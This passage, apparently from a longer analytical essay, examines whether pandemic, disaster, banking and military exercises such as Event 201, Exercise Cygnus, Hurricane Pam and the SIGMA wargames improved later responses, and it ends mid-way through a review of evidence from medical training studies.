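When COVID-19 appeared, people on social media claimed that the organisers of Event 201 had known about the pandemic in advance or even planned it. The exercise had involved a new coronavirus and taken place only weeks before the outbreak, and one of its sponsors was Bill Gates's foundation, which funds vaccines. The organisers had also put realistic news broadcasts from the scenario online, where anyone could share a clip without the accompanying explanation.

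The center responded in January 2020 that it had modelled a fictional pandemic and had not made a prediction, and that the inputs to its model did not match the new virus. This answer is right, but it doesn't explain the coincidence, and many people find such a large coincidence hard to accept.

Event 201's use of a coronavirus shortly before COVID-19 is much less surprising than it seems. Coronaviruses had already caused two deadly epidemics, SARS and MERS, so they were an obvious choice for a scenario. If organisers around the world ran ten pandemic exercises a year and one in five used a coronavirus, the chance of at least one coronavirus exercise in the year before a real coronavirus pandemic would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the next pandemic had been influenza, people would have pointed to an influenza exercise instead of Event 201.

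Dark Winter is a good comparison because some of its details were even closer to later events, and anyone looking for foreknowledge could make a striking list of them. Its opening briefing mentioned an associate of Osama bin Laden trying to buy biological weapons. In the final meeting, three newspapers received anonymous letters that threatened attacks with anthrax, among other diseases, unless American forces left Saudi Arabia. About three months after the exercise, al-Qaeda attacked the United States, and somebody posted real anthrax to news organisations.

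A list of Dark Winter's matches with later events would have to leave out most of the scenario. The disease was smallpox, the attackers struck shopping malls, and the evidence pointed to Iraq. A memo to the intelligence chiefs named bin Laden as one of the less likely suspects. A scenario with hundreds of details will match some later event on a few of them. The useful test of foresight is whether the match covers details that the writers could not have taken from the news. Event 201 also does badly on that test, since its fictional virus came from Brazilian pig farms.

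The Johns Hopkins center now begins its Dark Winter page with a notice saying that the scenario and the modelling inputs were fictional. The notice should help prevent misunderstandings, but it is not quite accurate, because the same page still cites data from real European outbreaks as a reason to fear smallpox. A more informative notice would list which numbers the designers measured, which they estimated and which they made up. Readers could then see that the scenario's vaccine stock was close to the real one, and that its million deaths depended on the assumption that each patient would infect ten people.

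## Did pandemic drills help governments when COVID-19 came?

Governments had been rehearsing their own pandemic plans for years before Event 201. A drill helps only if it exposes a real problem, somebody fixes it in time, and the fix suits the emergency that arrives. South Korea's exercise of December 2019 met all three conditions on a small scale. British and American exercises exposed many of the right problems, but their governments had fixed few of them by January 2020.

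### Two British exercises in 2016

In February 2016, British health officials held Exercise Alice to consider how England would cope with a large outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. South Korea had had a MERS outbreak the year before, and participants asked how it had quarantined about 17,000 people. They debated whether to make isolation compulsory and whether to use hotels for it. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a test for MERS with a plan to scale it up, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary self-isolation.

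*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, found that the health department never assigned these actions to anyone. The department's most senior civil servant said that staff had partly completed some of them, but nobody wrote the paper on South Korea or finished the work on quarantine. In September 2020, the department conceded that a fuller understanding of how Asian countries responded might have let it start building testing systems earlier. Of the lessons the UK missed, this may have been the easiest to learn, since one official could probably have written the paper in a few weeks.

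In Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from central government, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons responded to a simulated influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise report concluded that the UK's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

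As part of the follow-up, a ministerial committee agreed in February 2017 that the government should consider encouraging people in non-essential jobs to stay at home. It also wanted plans for pandemics with different characteristics, and work on more radical ways to slow transmission. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but its April work plan included none of these three items. The committee never met again. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that the stay-at-home policy the government imposed in March 2020 was "contrived in real time".

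By January 2020, officials working under the board had drafted a pandemic bill, which gave them a starting point for the emergency law that Parliament passed that March. They had also done some of the planning for excess deaths, but had not finished the plans for extra capacity in hospitals and social care or updated the 2011 national flu strategy. The programme was running two years late, partly because staff had moved to planning for a "no deal" exit from the European Union. But a senior official had already warned in August 2017 that the programme lacked resources.

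Hallett concludes that the UK would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its past exercises. This is probably right about hospitals and care homes, but less certain about early testing. Cygnus mostly produced lessons about coping with mass illness and death. The recommendations from Alice included more testing, but its scenario was an outbreak of 50 cases, and Public Health England, the agency responsible, considered a few hundred cases "large scale". Staff could have completed every action from both exercises and still been unable to test thousands of people a day.

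Many of the 2016 findings were also old. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 during the SARS epidemic, had already raised the need for contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes. Another exercise could remind officials of these problems, but they mainly needed money and staff to solve them.

### Two warnings in Washington

On 13 January 2017, a week before Donald Trump became president, outgoing Obama administration officials led his aides through a pandemic exercise. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Before Trump’s inauguration, a warning* (2020) reproduces Politico's account. In the scenario, a new strain of influenza was overwhelming health systems in Asia, some countries had banned travel, and health officials feared the worst influenza pandemic since 1918. The briefing also covered ventilator shortages and the need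 for a coordinated national response.

Politico reported in March 2020 that about 66% of the Trump officials who had attended the 2017 exercise no longer served in the White House, according to a summary on a political forum, *Obama officials walked Trump aides through global pandemic exercise in 2017*. That is a loss of about 29% a year over three years. Other Trump officials who attended told Politico that they remembered little of the briefing, as Hot Air's *Before Trump’s inauguration, a wargame* (2020) relates. Some Obama aides thought that many of their successors had attended only as a formality. These aides had a political reason to say so, but Trump's own officials reported the poor recall.

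Crimson Contagion, in August 2019, was a much more serious test. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it as a four-day functional exercise rather than a discussion. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council took part. In the scenario, a new bird flu spread from China. When it was declared a pandemic after 47 days, forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

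HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) accurately warned of problems the United States would face with COVID-19. It found that HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments. States did not know which channels to use to request supplies or report information. The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and could not count on importing them because every other country would want them too. HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as scientists identified the virus, and any delay would let other buyers order first.

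Congress's first emergency package, worth about $8.3 billion, became law on 6 March 2020, nearly eight weeks after China released the genome of the new coronavirus. By then American hospitals were competing for masks.

The report was too pessimistic in warning that money from the government's main disaster fund would probably be unavailable because the law did not define a flu pandemic as a major disaster. In spring 2020, Trump approved major disaster declarations for every state anyway. A president could largely remove the legal obstacle that the exercise had assumed, but only a president could have told the players whether he would do so.

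According to HuffPost, The New York Times reported that the administration did little about many of the lessons. That criticism is fair for only some of them. Robert Kadlec, the official in charge, signed his introduction to the report on 9 December 2019, about six weeks before the first confirmed American case. Nobody could have built a mask industry in that time, or even in the five months between the exercise and that case. But the government could have decided which department was in charge and told the states whom to call, at almost no cost.

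### South Korea's head start

On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean specialists worked through a fictional outbreak in which a family caught pneumonia on a trip to China and the unknown disease spread to colleagues and medical staff. In the scenario, the cause turned out to be a new coronavirus. Two weeks later, the authorities in Wuhan announced a real cluster of unexplained pneumonia.

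Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the drill, called its timing "blind luck" but said it had saved much time in developing tests and identifying cases, according to Reuters' report in RNZ's *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (2020). The laboratory team had chosen the subject deliberately and had been preparing a coronavirus scenario since September 2018, according to its own paper, *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks* (2020).

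*Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of what the drill changed. The agency already had a procedure for unexplained pneumonia, which checked samples for 31 known viruses, bacteria and fungi but could miss a new coronavirus. During the exercise, the team realised that it needed a "pan-coronavirus" test, which looks for a stretch of genetic material that is similar in all coronaviruses. If the test is positive, the laboratory reads the sequence to identify the coronavirus.

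| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2019 | The exercise shows the need for a pan-coronavirus test |
| 31 December | Wuhan announces a cluster of unexplained pneumonia |
| 7 January 2020 | The agency tests its first suspected patient, including with the new test, and finds nothing |
| 12 January | China releases the genome of the new virus |
| 13 January | The World Health Organization's website carries a test made specifically for it |
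| 19–20 January | The pan-coronavirus test is positive for a traveller from Wuhan, and sequencing confirms the country's first case |
| 22–24 January | All 18 regional public laboratories begin using the pan-coronavirus test |
| 31 January | Those laboratories and an airport quarantine station can use the specific test |
| 9 March | 118 institutions can run about 20,000 tests a day |

In less than five weeks, a finding from the exercise had led to a tool that detected a real case. No other government exercise from before the pandemic has such a well-documented result.

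The benefit was still modest. Reuters reported that the agency had its testing method ready on 4 January, nine days before the specific test appeared online. In that time it tested one patient, who did not have the virus. The method became useful later, when the traveller arrived and when it let regional laboratories start work about a week before they had the specific test. Without the exercise, the agency might have hurried the specific test out sooner, so the exercise probably saved between a few days and two weeks.

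Even a short head start can help in an epidemic. If infections double every five days and nobody intervenes, 100 infections become 400 in ten days, so a health agency that starts ten days earlier has a quarter as many people to find.

### How much was due to MERS?

Reuters credited the exercise with a key role in slowing the epidemic in South Korea. The country may instead have succeeded because it rebuilt its whole system after the 2015 MERS outbreak, when the public heavily criticised the disease agency. The Japan Times (2022) says that outbreak led South Korea to hold such drills and influenced the choice of subject.

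Most of the evidence suggests that South Korea's experience with MERS helped more than the drill. The drill produced a test, but the 20,000 tests a day depended on private laboratories and commercial kits. Of the 118 institutions that could test by 9 March, 95 were hospitals. They could use new kits quickly because South Korea had created an emergency approval system after MERS, when a lack of approved kits had slowed testing. The government took about 60 days to bring in private laboratories when it first used the system, for the Zika virus in 2016, and about ten days in 2020. The Zika response was therefore a kind of rehearsal too, and it probably saved more time than the tabletop exercise.

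Hallett also credits South Korea's additional hospital and isolation capacity. Taiwan, which had learned from SARS, traced contacts and restricted travel early, and it also limited the spread of COVID-19. Its success suggests that a country could do well without South Korea's lucky choice of scenario, though Taiwan may have held useful exercises of its own.

Kim and colleagues call the exercise and the existing diagnostic procedure "essential" for identifying the virus quickly. They work for the agency that designed both, so they are not neutral, but the dates they report support a weaker claim. The drill would have let a country with a laboratory network start testing a little earlier, but a country without one would have had a good test and few places to run it.

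The drill was itself a result of the reforms. The agency formed the laboratory team in 2018 because of MERS and staffed it with people who could design a test themselves, so South Korea's participants could start work on their main finding right away. The UK's Exercise Alice drew on the same outbreak and also called for a scalable test, but its participants waited for a department to assign the work.

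### Do better-prepared countries have fewer deaths?

Three countries are too few to show whether preparation generally works, so researchers have compared many countries' preparedness scores with their death rates. The best-known scores come from the Global Health Security Index. Johns Hopkins and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, published it in October 2019, ranking the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both countries then had high death tolls, and early comparisons often found that countries with better scores reported more COVID-19 deaths.

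Some later analyses found the opposite after correcting for undercounted deaths and for age. Countries with low scores tended to be poorer and to miss more of their COVID-19 deaths. They also tended to have younger populations, and young people were much less likely to die if infected.

An invented example shows how much these corrections can matter. Suppose a high-scoring country reports 1,800 deaths per million people and misses 10% of its deaths, while a low-scoring country reports 500 and misses 80%. The true rates are 2,000 and 2,500. If the high-scoring country's older population also makes each infection twice as deadly, its rate would have been 1,000 with the other country's mix of ages. Its reported death rate is more than three times the low-scoring country's, but after both corrections it is less than half.

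Some later analyses found no benefit, and the results depend on which deaths researchers count and what else they adjust for. The results are also weak evidence about drills, because an index combines laboratories, hospitals, laws and many other things, and rich countries have more of most of them. Even a strong link between high scores and low death rates would not show that exercises had contributed.

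Another weakness of these scores is that they reward a country for having a plan but cannot show whether ministers will want to use it. Hallett notes that the UK government might have taken reassurance from its ranking, but that the country was prepared only to carry out its 2011 flu strategy. That strategy aimed to manage the casualties of a pandemic rather than prevent them, and the government effectively abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

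### How governments lost the lessons

Cygnus began in the seventh week of a pandemic, when the virus had already spread widely, so nobody could practise stopping it. This was a bigger flaw than the choice of influenza, because a flu exercise that started with the first case could have raised many of the questions that COVID-19 did. Alice did involve a coronavirus, but with only 50 cases it lacked the pandemic scale of Cygnus. The two exercises were held eight months apart, and Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered them together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. She recommends that outside experts challenge the design of future exercises.

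Crimson Contagion correctly predicted a shortage of masks, so a better scenario would have done little to help. Its organisers could not make Congress spend $10 billion on an emergency that had not happened yet. British officials had a similar problem on a smaller scale. The government paused research into how East Asian countries ran quarantines to free staff for other work. Organisers can make action more likely by putting a price and a deadline on each recommendation, but elected politicians may still prefer to spend the money on something else.

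Staff turnover is easier to deal with. By January 2020, the UK's prime minister and health secretary had both changed since Cygnus. The new health secretary, Matt Hancock, told the inquiry that the existence of the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had reassured him. The board then did not meet for a year. The follow-up to the exercise may have done some harm by persuading a minister that somebody was solving the problem.

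Hallett recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. If participants left as quickly as Trump's aides did, only about 36% would remain when the next one began. The figure may be higher in Britain, where civil servants don't leave with each change of government. Still, lessons are more likely to last if they are built into a law, a laboratory method or a contract than if people have to remember them. The UK's draft bill outlasted the ministers who had asked for it, but the January 2017 exercise seems to have left little beyond what participants remembered.

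Senior leaders may also skip the exercise, attend without paying attention, or stop supervising the work afterwards, as the UK's ministerial committee did. Local leaders often don't hear about the exercise. Only eight of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus, and the association that represents English and Welsh councils did not learn of Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the discussion of quarantine would have changed local planning.

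These failures compound. Suppose a lesson has a 70% chance of meeting each of four conditions: it suits the next emergency, reaches somebody with authority, gets money, and is still in place when the emergency comes. Its chance of helping is then 24%. A perfect scenario, which makes the lesson certain to suit the emergency, raises this to 34%, while raising all four chances to 90% gives 66%. Organisers who work only on realism are therefore addressing a small part of the problem.

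### Exercise Pegasus

The UK government held a new national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. Its main dates covered the emergence (18 September), containment (9 October) and mitigation (30 October) of a pandemic, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The simulated pandemic was caused by a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

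The design of Exercise Pegasus addresses several criticisms of the 2016 exercises. It started with the disease's emergence, so participants could try to contain it, and the disease was neither influenza nor a coronavirus. Every government department and thousands of people took part. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes it as a "Tier 1" exercise, meaning that ministers participate and the government activates its national crisis centre.

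The full findings do not seem to have been published by early October 2026. In January, a minister told the House of Lords that a final phase, on recovery, would take place that summer, with a report in the winter, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The inquiry had recommended that governments publish findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, as Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports. Counting from the last main day in October 2025, those deadlines passed in January and April 2026. A health service that learned of a weakness in its containment plans in October 2025 shouldn't have to wait a year for the written findings, even if the government can say the exercise was not over until the recovery phase.

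A new pandemic strategy, published on 25 March 2026, already draws on early results from Pegasus, according to ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026). National Health Executive lists commitments to draft a bill covering all kinds of pandemic, expand services for mass testing and contact tracing, and stockpile laboratory chemicals. These measures are sensible, but the inquiry had already called for much of this, so they do not show what Pegasus added. When the full report appears, it will be worth checking whether each action has a named owner, a budget and a deadline, because the 12 actions from Exercise Alice had no owner.

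## What happened when war, flood and bank games came true?

As with Exercise Cygnus, officials in Louisiana and at the UK Treasury rehearsed a disaster, agreed on what was missing, and had not finished supplying it when the disaster came. Before the United States began its long bombing campaign against North Vietnam, senior American officials saw wargame results suggesting that bombing would fail, and several dismissed them. The usual example of success is the US Navy's preparation for war with Japan, but the evidence for it comes largely from an admiral who had studied at the college that ran the games.

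### Hurricane Pam and the missing buses

In September 1998, Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. Much of the city is below sea level, and its levees would trap floodwater from a big storm. In August 2000, Louisiana's planners asked FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to pay for a response plan. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina, reports that the money for an exercise did not arrive until 2004.

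In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state, local and volunteer agencies worked through the effects of Pam, a fictional slow-moving hurricane that flooded the city, killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 in need of evacuation afterwards. Planners normally write a plan and then test it, but these had only six weeks to prepare, so they decided to hold the exercise first and write the plan from it. Two weeks after the exercise, a contractor had turned the participants' notes into a 120-page draft.

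Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, and responders used parts of the draft. Boat and helicopter crews followed its method of dropping people on the nearest dry ground and going back for more. Medical teams screened survivors at two of the three staging areas that participants had planned. But the method also required vehicles to take people onward, and nobody had arranged enough. Some of those rescued waited for days without food or water.

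The planners knew about this gap. At a follow-up workshop in late July 2005, they reported that they were less than 10% done with transport. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The planners were also still far from agreeing on how many buses they needed. The workshop's timeline called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be ready 50 hours before a hurricane arrived, while a FEMA official had suggested using 5,000 buses to move 75,000 people a day. To move that many people, 600 buses carrying 50 people each would have to make two and a half trips a day, while 5,000 buses would need to carry only 15 people each. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina arrived, when the workshop's timeline required the buses to be ready already.

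A lack of small sums caused some of the delay. FEMA eventually committed more than $1.5 million to the project, but it postponed a session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. In *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate faults Louisiana for not giving more thought to filling such gaps itself. To save money, the organisers had also dropped pre-storm evacuation from the exercise, reasoning that other studies covered it. According to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins said the cuts had also led them to replace a storm that breached the levees, as Katrina later did, with a milder one.

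The exercise was much less accurate about deaths. Katrina killed more than 1,500 people, according to the Senate report's executive summary, so Pam's figure was about 45 times too high. One reason is that the exercise omitted the evacuation before the storm, when most residents left. The error did little harm, because rescuers needed buses and medical staging areas either way.

State and local officials said that ideas from Pam had reduced the damage, and the contractor's chief executive said the exercise had saved lives, but they all had an interest in saying so. The medical staging areas are better evidence because they can be traced from the draft to the response, though rescuers might have improvised something similar without the draft.

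### Three years' notice of a bank run

In the 2000s, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority shared responsibility for handling a British banking crisis. One of their first joint exercises, in 2004, tested what they could do if a major institution ran short of cash. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the exercise report noted that they had given little thought to how to deal with an insolvent bank whose failure could damage others, or to who would do it. In 2005, the three authorities concluded that the law allowed them only to bail out such a bank or to let it fail and deal with the consequences.

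The economy was doing well, and Treasury officials did not consider the problem a priority. After two more exercises, in December 2006 and March 2007, the authorities decided to develop a special procedure for failing banks. In May they agreed to write a consultation document. They published a first discussion paper in October 2007, a month after the run.

Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, relied on borrowing from other financial institutions, which began to cut their lending in August 2007. On 14 September, it announced an emergency loan from the Bank of England. Customers queued outside its branches and withdrew £4.6 billion over a few days. Joining the queue was sensible because deposit insurance then covered all of the first £2,000 but only 90% of the next £33,000. Someone with £20,000 in the bank could lose £1,800 and wait months for the rest. The queues ended after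 the Treasury promised on 17 September to guarantee deposits.

The gap that officials had identified in 2004 now limited their choices. Ordinary insolvency would have frozen people's savings for months and could have cost taxpayers £2 billion to £10 billion. The Treasury also considered winding the bank down, but Northern Rock closed accounts by hand and expected to take 10 to 12 weeks to repay everyone, with mistakes in a quarter of cases. Officials started work on a nationalisation law in September, and the government used it in February 2008. That work took about five months, so officials could have finished a law for failing banks well before the run if they had started after the 2004 exercise.

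The Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* found that officials had also gone into the run without a plan for announcing a deposit guarantee and with nobody clearly in charge. Yet on 12 September 2007, two days before the loan was announced, the Bank's executives believed that recent events had proven the "sense and strength" of the three-way arrangement, according to the Chartered Management Institute's *BoE management was ill prepared for economic crisis, minutes show*. The exercises may have added to their confidence, but there is no direct evidence of that.

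*Northern Rock risk revealed in 2004* (Cohen and Giles, 2009) reported that the 2004 exercise had centred on Northern Rock and HBOS, another large mortgage lender that later needed rescuing. Regulators chose the scenario because they were worried about banks that depended on this kind of borrowing. After the exercise, they concluded that they could not force profitable, growing banks to change. The authorities confirmed that the two banks were central to the exercise but said its purpose was to find weak regulatory practices, not to predict which bank would fail.

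The organisers assumed that the lending would stop, so the exercise could show which banks would suffer if it did, but not how likely that was. This is a fair defence against the charge of ignoring a prediction, but it doesn't justify leaving the law unchanged, because officials would have needed a way to handle a failing bank whichever one it was.

The authorities handled a second bank failure better. On 27 September 2008, regulators declared the mortgage bank Bradford & Bingley in default, and by 29 September the authorities had sold its deposits and branches. They had been watching the bank and had the new law. The National Audit Office attributes the improvement to their experience with Northern Rock. As with MERS in South Korea, a real emergency led to reforms that exercises had not.

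### Why the SIGMA games did not stop the bombing

In Louisiana and London, officials accepted the findings but were slow to act on them. In the SIGMA games, which the Pentagon ran between 1962 and 1967 to explore a war in Vietnam, powerful participants instead thought the findings were wrong.

In SIGMA I-64, held from 6 to 9 April 1964, three teams of about 15 people made two moves each, and umpires used their judgement to decide the results, according to the catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that, across the whole series, the American team tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up and failed in game after game. It also reports that, after the first game, the communist team explained that it had aimed to win even if that took years, while the Americans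 seemed to aim only not to lose.

One quotation Schneider and Ganz use is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1964, the game's director wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids. An air force general could have agreed and still argued that American bombers would deliver far more. The better evidence is that American air campaigns also failed in the games, with different scenarios and players.

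Many senior officials knew the results. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, and Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The final reports reached cabinet members. CIA Director John McCone and George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, both recorded that the games had made them doubt the value of bombing. In 1964, Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a game had just shown that they would not work.

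Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson, though Bundy advised Johnson directly and could have told him. Bundy, LeMay and McNamara all attacked the games as useless and biased. They said the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara also thought they relied too much on human emotions and too little on calculations of damage.

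Their objection had some merit. Umpires had decided what the bombing achieved, so the games could not show what real bombs would do. Ball had other evidence from helping to direct the American survey of the bombing of Germany in the Second World War, so he probably had doubts before he played. He could cite the game as a recent example, but it gave colleagues who trusted bombing little reason to change their minds.

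Even a president who believed the result might have gone ahead. If Johnson thought bombing had a 20% chance of saving South Vietnam and withdrawal had none, learning that the chance was really 5% would still have left bombing as the better way to try to save it. To choose withdrawal, he would also have had to accept that a failed campaign would do more harm than leaving. The games did point to a long war and trouble with public opinion, but those problems were years away, while the collapse of South Vietnam seemed close.

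According to the Hoover Institution, which holds an archive of the games, the games also predicted the dates on which the United States would start its bombing campaign and land Marines at Da Nang. Both happened in March 1965. Some of the players were advising on the same decisions in their real jobs, which makes the predictions less impressive. Still, they suggest that the games were good at showing what the American government would do. The American players kept choosing to bomb, as the government did.

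### What did the Naval War College games change?

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College refought old battles and played imaginary wars against Britain, then increasingly against Japan. In 1960, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told students there that so many people had played the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". In a longer version of the quote, published in the Navy Matters blog post *War Games* (2013), he made an exception for the kamikaze attacks near the end of the war.

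Nimitz, a graduate of the college, was exaggerating to its students. The attack on Pearl Harbor badly surprised the Navy. In a thesis on American intelligence between the wars, Pyke (2016) finds that assessments of Japan's strategy and industry were highly accurate but those of its tactics and technology were flawed. Pyke considers the strategic and industrial assessments far more important, because the Americans planned to win a long war of attrition.

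The claim is also easier to satisfy because there were so many games. Suppose each game had a 10% chance of including a particular event, such as a night attack on a landing force. Somebody would almost certainly have played it across 100 games. But an officer who played in five games would have had only a 41% chance of seeing it, and might not have remembered it ten years later.

An essay on the Hoover Institution's website argues that the games were influential but that the story told about them is partly a myth. Naval leaders in Washington often overlooked or dismissed them. William Sims, the college's first president after the First World War, had made matters worse by testifying against the secretary of the Navy in Congress. The essay argues that the games had their effect through the students, many of whom first thought seriously about aircraft and submarines while playing. The students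 later planned the campaigns and helped to choose the ships.

This explanation is believable, and it fits the view that games are best at teaching. The college pushed the Navy to invest in aircraft carriers and amphibious landings, and the Navy used both to defeat Japan. But naval officers were also testing carriers at sea, and the geography of the Pacific made it clear that a war with Japan would involve capturing islands. So many of the Navy's wartime commanders had attended the college that historians have no good comparison group of admirals who never played. Historians can show that the games trained officers to think about the right war, but not how differently those officers would have fought if they hadn't played.

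### The carriers that came back before Midway

The story that umpires cancelled the sinking of Japan's carriers in a game before the Battle of Midway comes mainly from a memoir by two naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. In the memoir, however, the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, overruled Okumiya, who was an umpire. In May 1942, Okumiya rolled dice for an attack by American bombers based on Midway and ruled that nine hits had sunk two carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*, and *Kaga* later reappeared for the next stage of the game.

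Ugaki's ruling was closer than the dice to what happened in that part of the real battle. On 4 June, aircraft based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly and did not hit one. Dive bombers from American carriers then sank all four. The dice had therefore produced roughly the right kind of loss but attributed it to the wrong aircraft. Bringing *Kaga* back let the players continue, as refloating the American fleet did in Millennium Challenge 2002.

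According to Fuchida's memoir, Ugaki asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared while its planes were away attacking Midway, and he got only a vague answer. The force faced a similar situation a month later. Historians have found serious errors in Fuchida's account of the battle, so the details of the game are uncertain too. If they are right, the Japanese staff's main failure was leaving Ugaki's question without a clear answer, which correcting the dice would not have fixed.

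| Exercise | Main finding | Before the real event | Real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam, 2004 | Survivors would need rescue, medical care and transport | Planners drafted methods for the first two but had not arranged enough buses | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| UK bank exercises, 2004–07 | The law offered only a bailout or a collapse | The Treasury gave the problem low priority | Run on Northern Rock, 2007 |
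| SIGMA games, from 1962 | Bombing would not make North Vietnam give in | Some players changed their minds, but McNamara and Bundy did not | US bombing campaign, from 1965 |
| Naval War College games, 1919–41 | The Navy would need carriers and landing forces against Japan | Former students rose to senior posts | Pacific war, 1941–45 |
| Japanese staff game, 1942 | The carriers could be attacked while their planes were away | The staff had no clear answer | Battle of Midway, 1942 |

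### The games nobody remembers

These five cases are famous because something dramatic followed, but most exercises have no such sequel. As with Event 201, people remember the exercise that happened to match the next crisis. The British authorities that rehearsed a bank failure also rehearsed a cyberattack and a flu pandemic. More than 1,000 people from the authorities and about 80 other organisations took part in an exercise on widespread disruption in London and other financial centres, according to Mortgage Professional America's *UK financial sector tests crisis preparations*. Parker (2006) reported in the Financial Times that European regulators simulated the collapse of a bank with operations in several large countries in April 2006.

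The games also contained errors, which people tend to leave out when they retell the story. Pam is remembered more for the flooded city than for its mistaken projection of 67,000 deaths. The Polish coup in MIT's 1958 game never happened, and that game seldom appears in lists of famous wargames.

Successful preparation can also go unrecorded. If the Treasury had got its law passed in 2006 and sold Northern Rock's deposits over a weekend, there would have been no queues and probably no parliamentary inquiry into them. Much of what is known about Pam and the British exercises comes from investigators trying to explain a failure. Accounts of success more often come from participants or the institutions that ran the games, as with Nimitz.

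Judging exercises only from inquiries can be misleading. Suppose organisations hold 1,000 exercises, and 50 are followed by a similar emergency. In 30 of those cases, someone has already fixed the main problem, and the emergency passes with little notice. In the other 20, no one has, and an inquiry follows. A historian who relies on the inquiries will conclude that organisations ignored the lesson every time, when they ignored it 40% of the time. The historian will also think that exercises predict emergencies very well, because the inquiries leave out the 950 exercises that were not followed by a similar emergency.

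Famous cases can show how preparation succeeds or fails, such as when responders use an unfinished plan or a missing $15,000 delays one. They can't show how often either happens. Schneider and Ganz compare the SIGMA games with recent wargames about Taiwan, in which a war with China is costly and hard to control, and worry that leaders will again ignore the warning. The Taiwan games may well be right, but SIGMA's success is weak evidence of that when we don't know how many equally gloomy games turned out to be wrong.

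An organisation could find out more by listing every exercise it ran over ten years, including the dull ones, and recording what each recommended, what staff did about it, and whether a similar emergency followed. The UK Treasury would be a good first case. In 2015, MPs were still urging it to hold war games with the Bank of England and the new financial regulator, according to UK Parliament's *Treasury has not learned a key lesson of 2007 crash*.

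## Does rehearsal measurably improve later performance?

Researchers have tried to measure how often rehearsal helps by comparing people who practised with people who did not, because famous cases can't show this. Most of these studies are in medicine. There is good evidence that practice improves performance in the next exercise, but mixed evidence that it improves the care of real patients. There is almost no evidence about the kind of decision a cabinet would face in an AI crisis.

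Researchers have measured whether participants liked an exercise, what they learned, and how they performed in a later exercise or a real emergency. Few studies measure performance in a real emergency, which is the reason for rehearsing. A 2017 review led by Skryabina, a researcher at Public Health England, covered 86 studies of health emergency exercises. The studies reported immediate benefits, such as a better understanding of people's roles and the discovery of gaps in plans, but only a few looked at long-term effects on people's work or on the response to a real emergency. In July 2025, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* screened those 86 studies and another 353 search results, and only 15 met its criteria.

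According to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, the United States has spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but the evidence that its disaster response improved is mostly anecdotal. One reason is that large emergencies are too rare for statistical tests.

### What participants say and what they know

Participants usually rate exercises highly. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency after a tabletop exercise on pandemic planning, though they had no way of knowing whether this was true. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants gave the lowest ratings for identifying key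 gaps. This is worrying because finding gaps is one of the main reasons to hold an exercise.

Tests of knowledge are more informative because participants can fail them. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on a course in which maternity staff practise emergencies together. In one trial, 133 participants scored an average of 80 out of 185 on a multiple-choice test before training and 101 afterwards.

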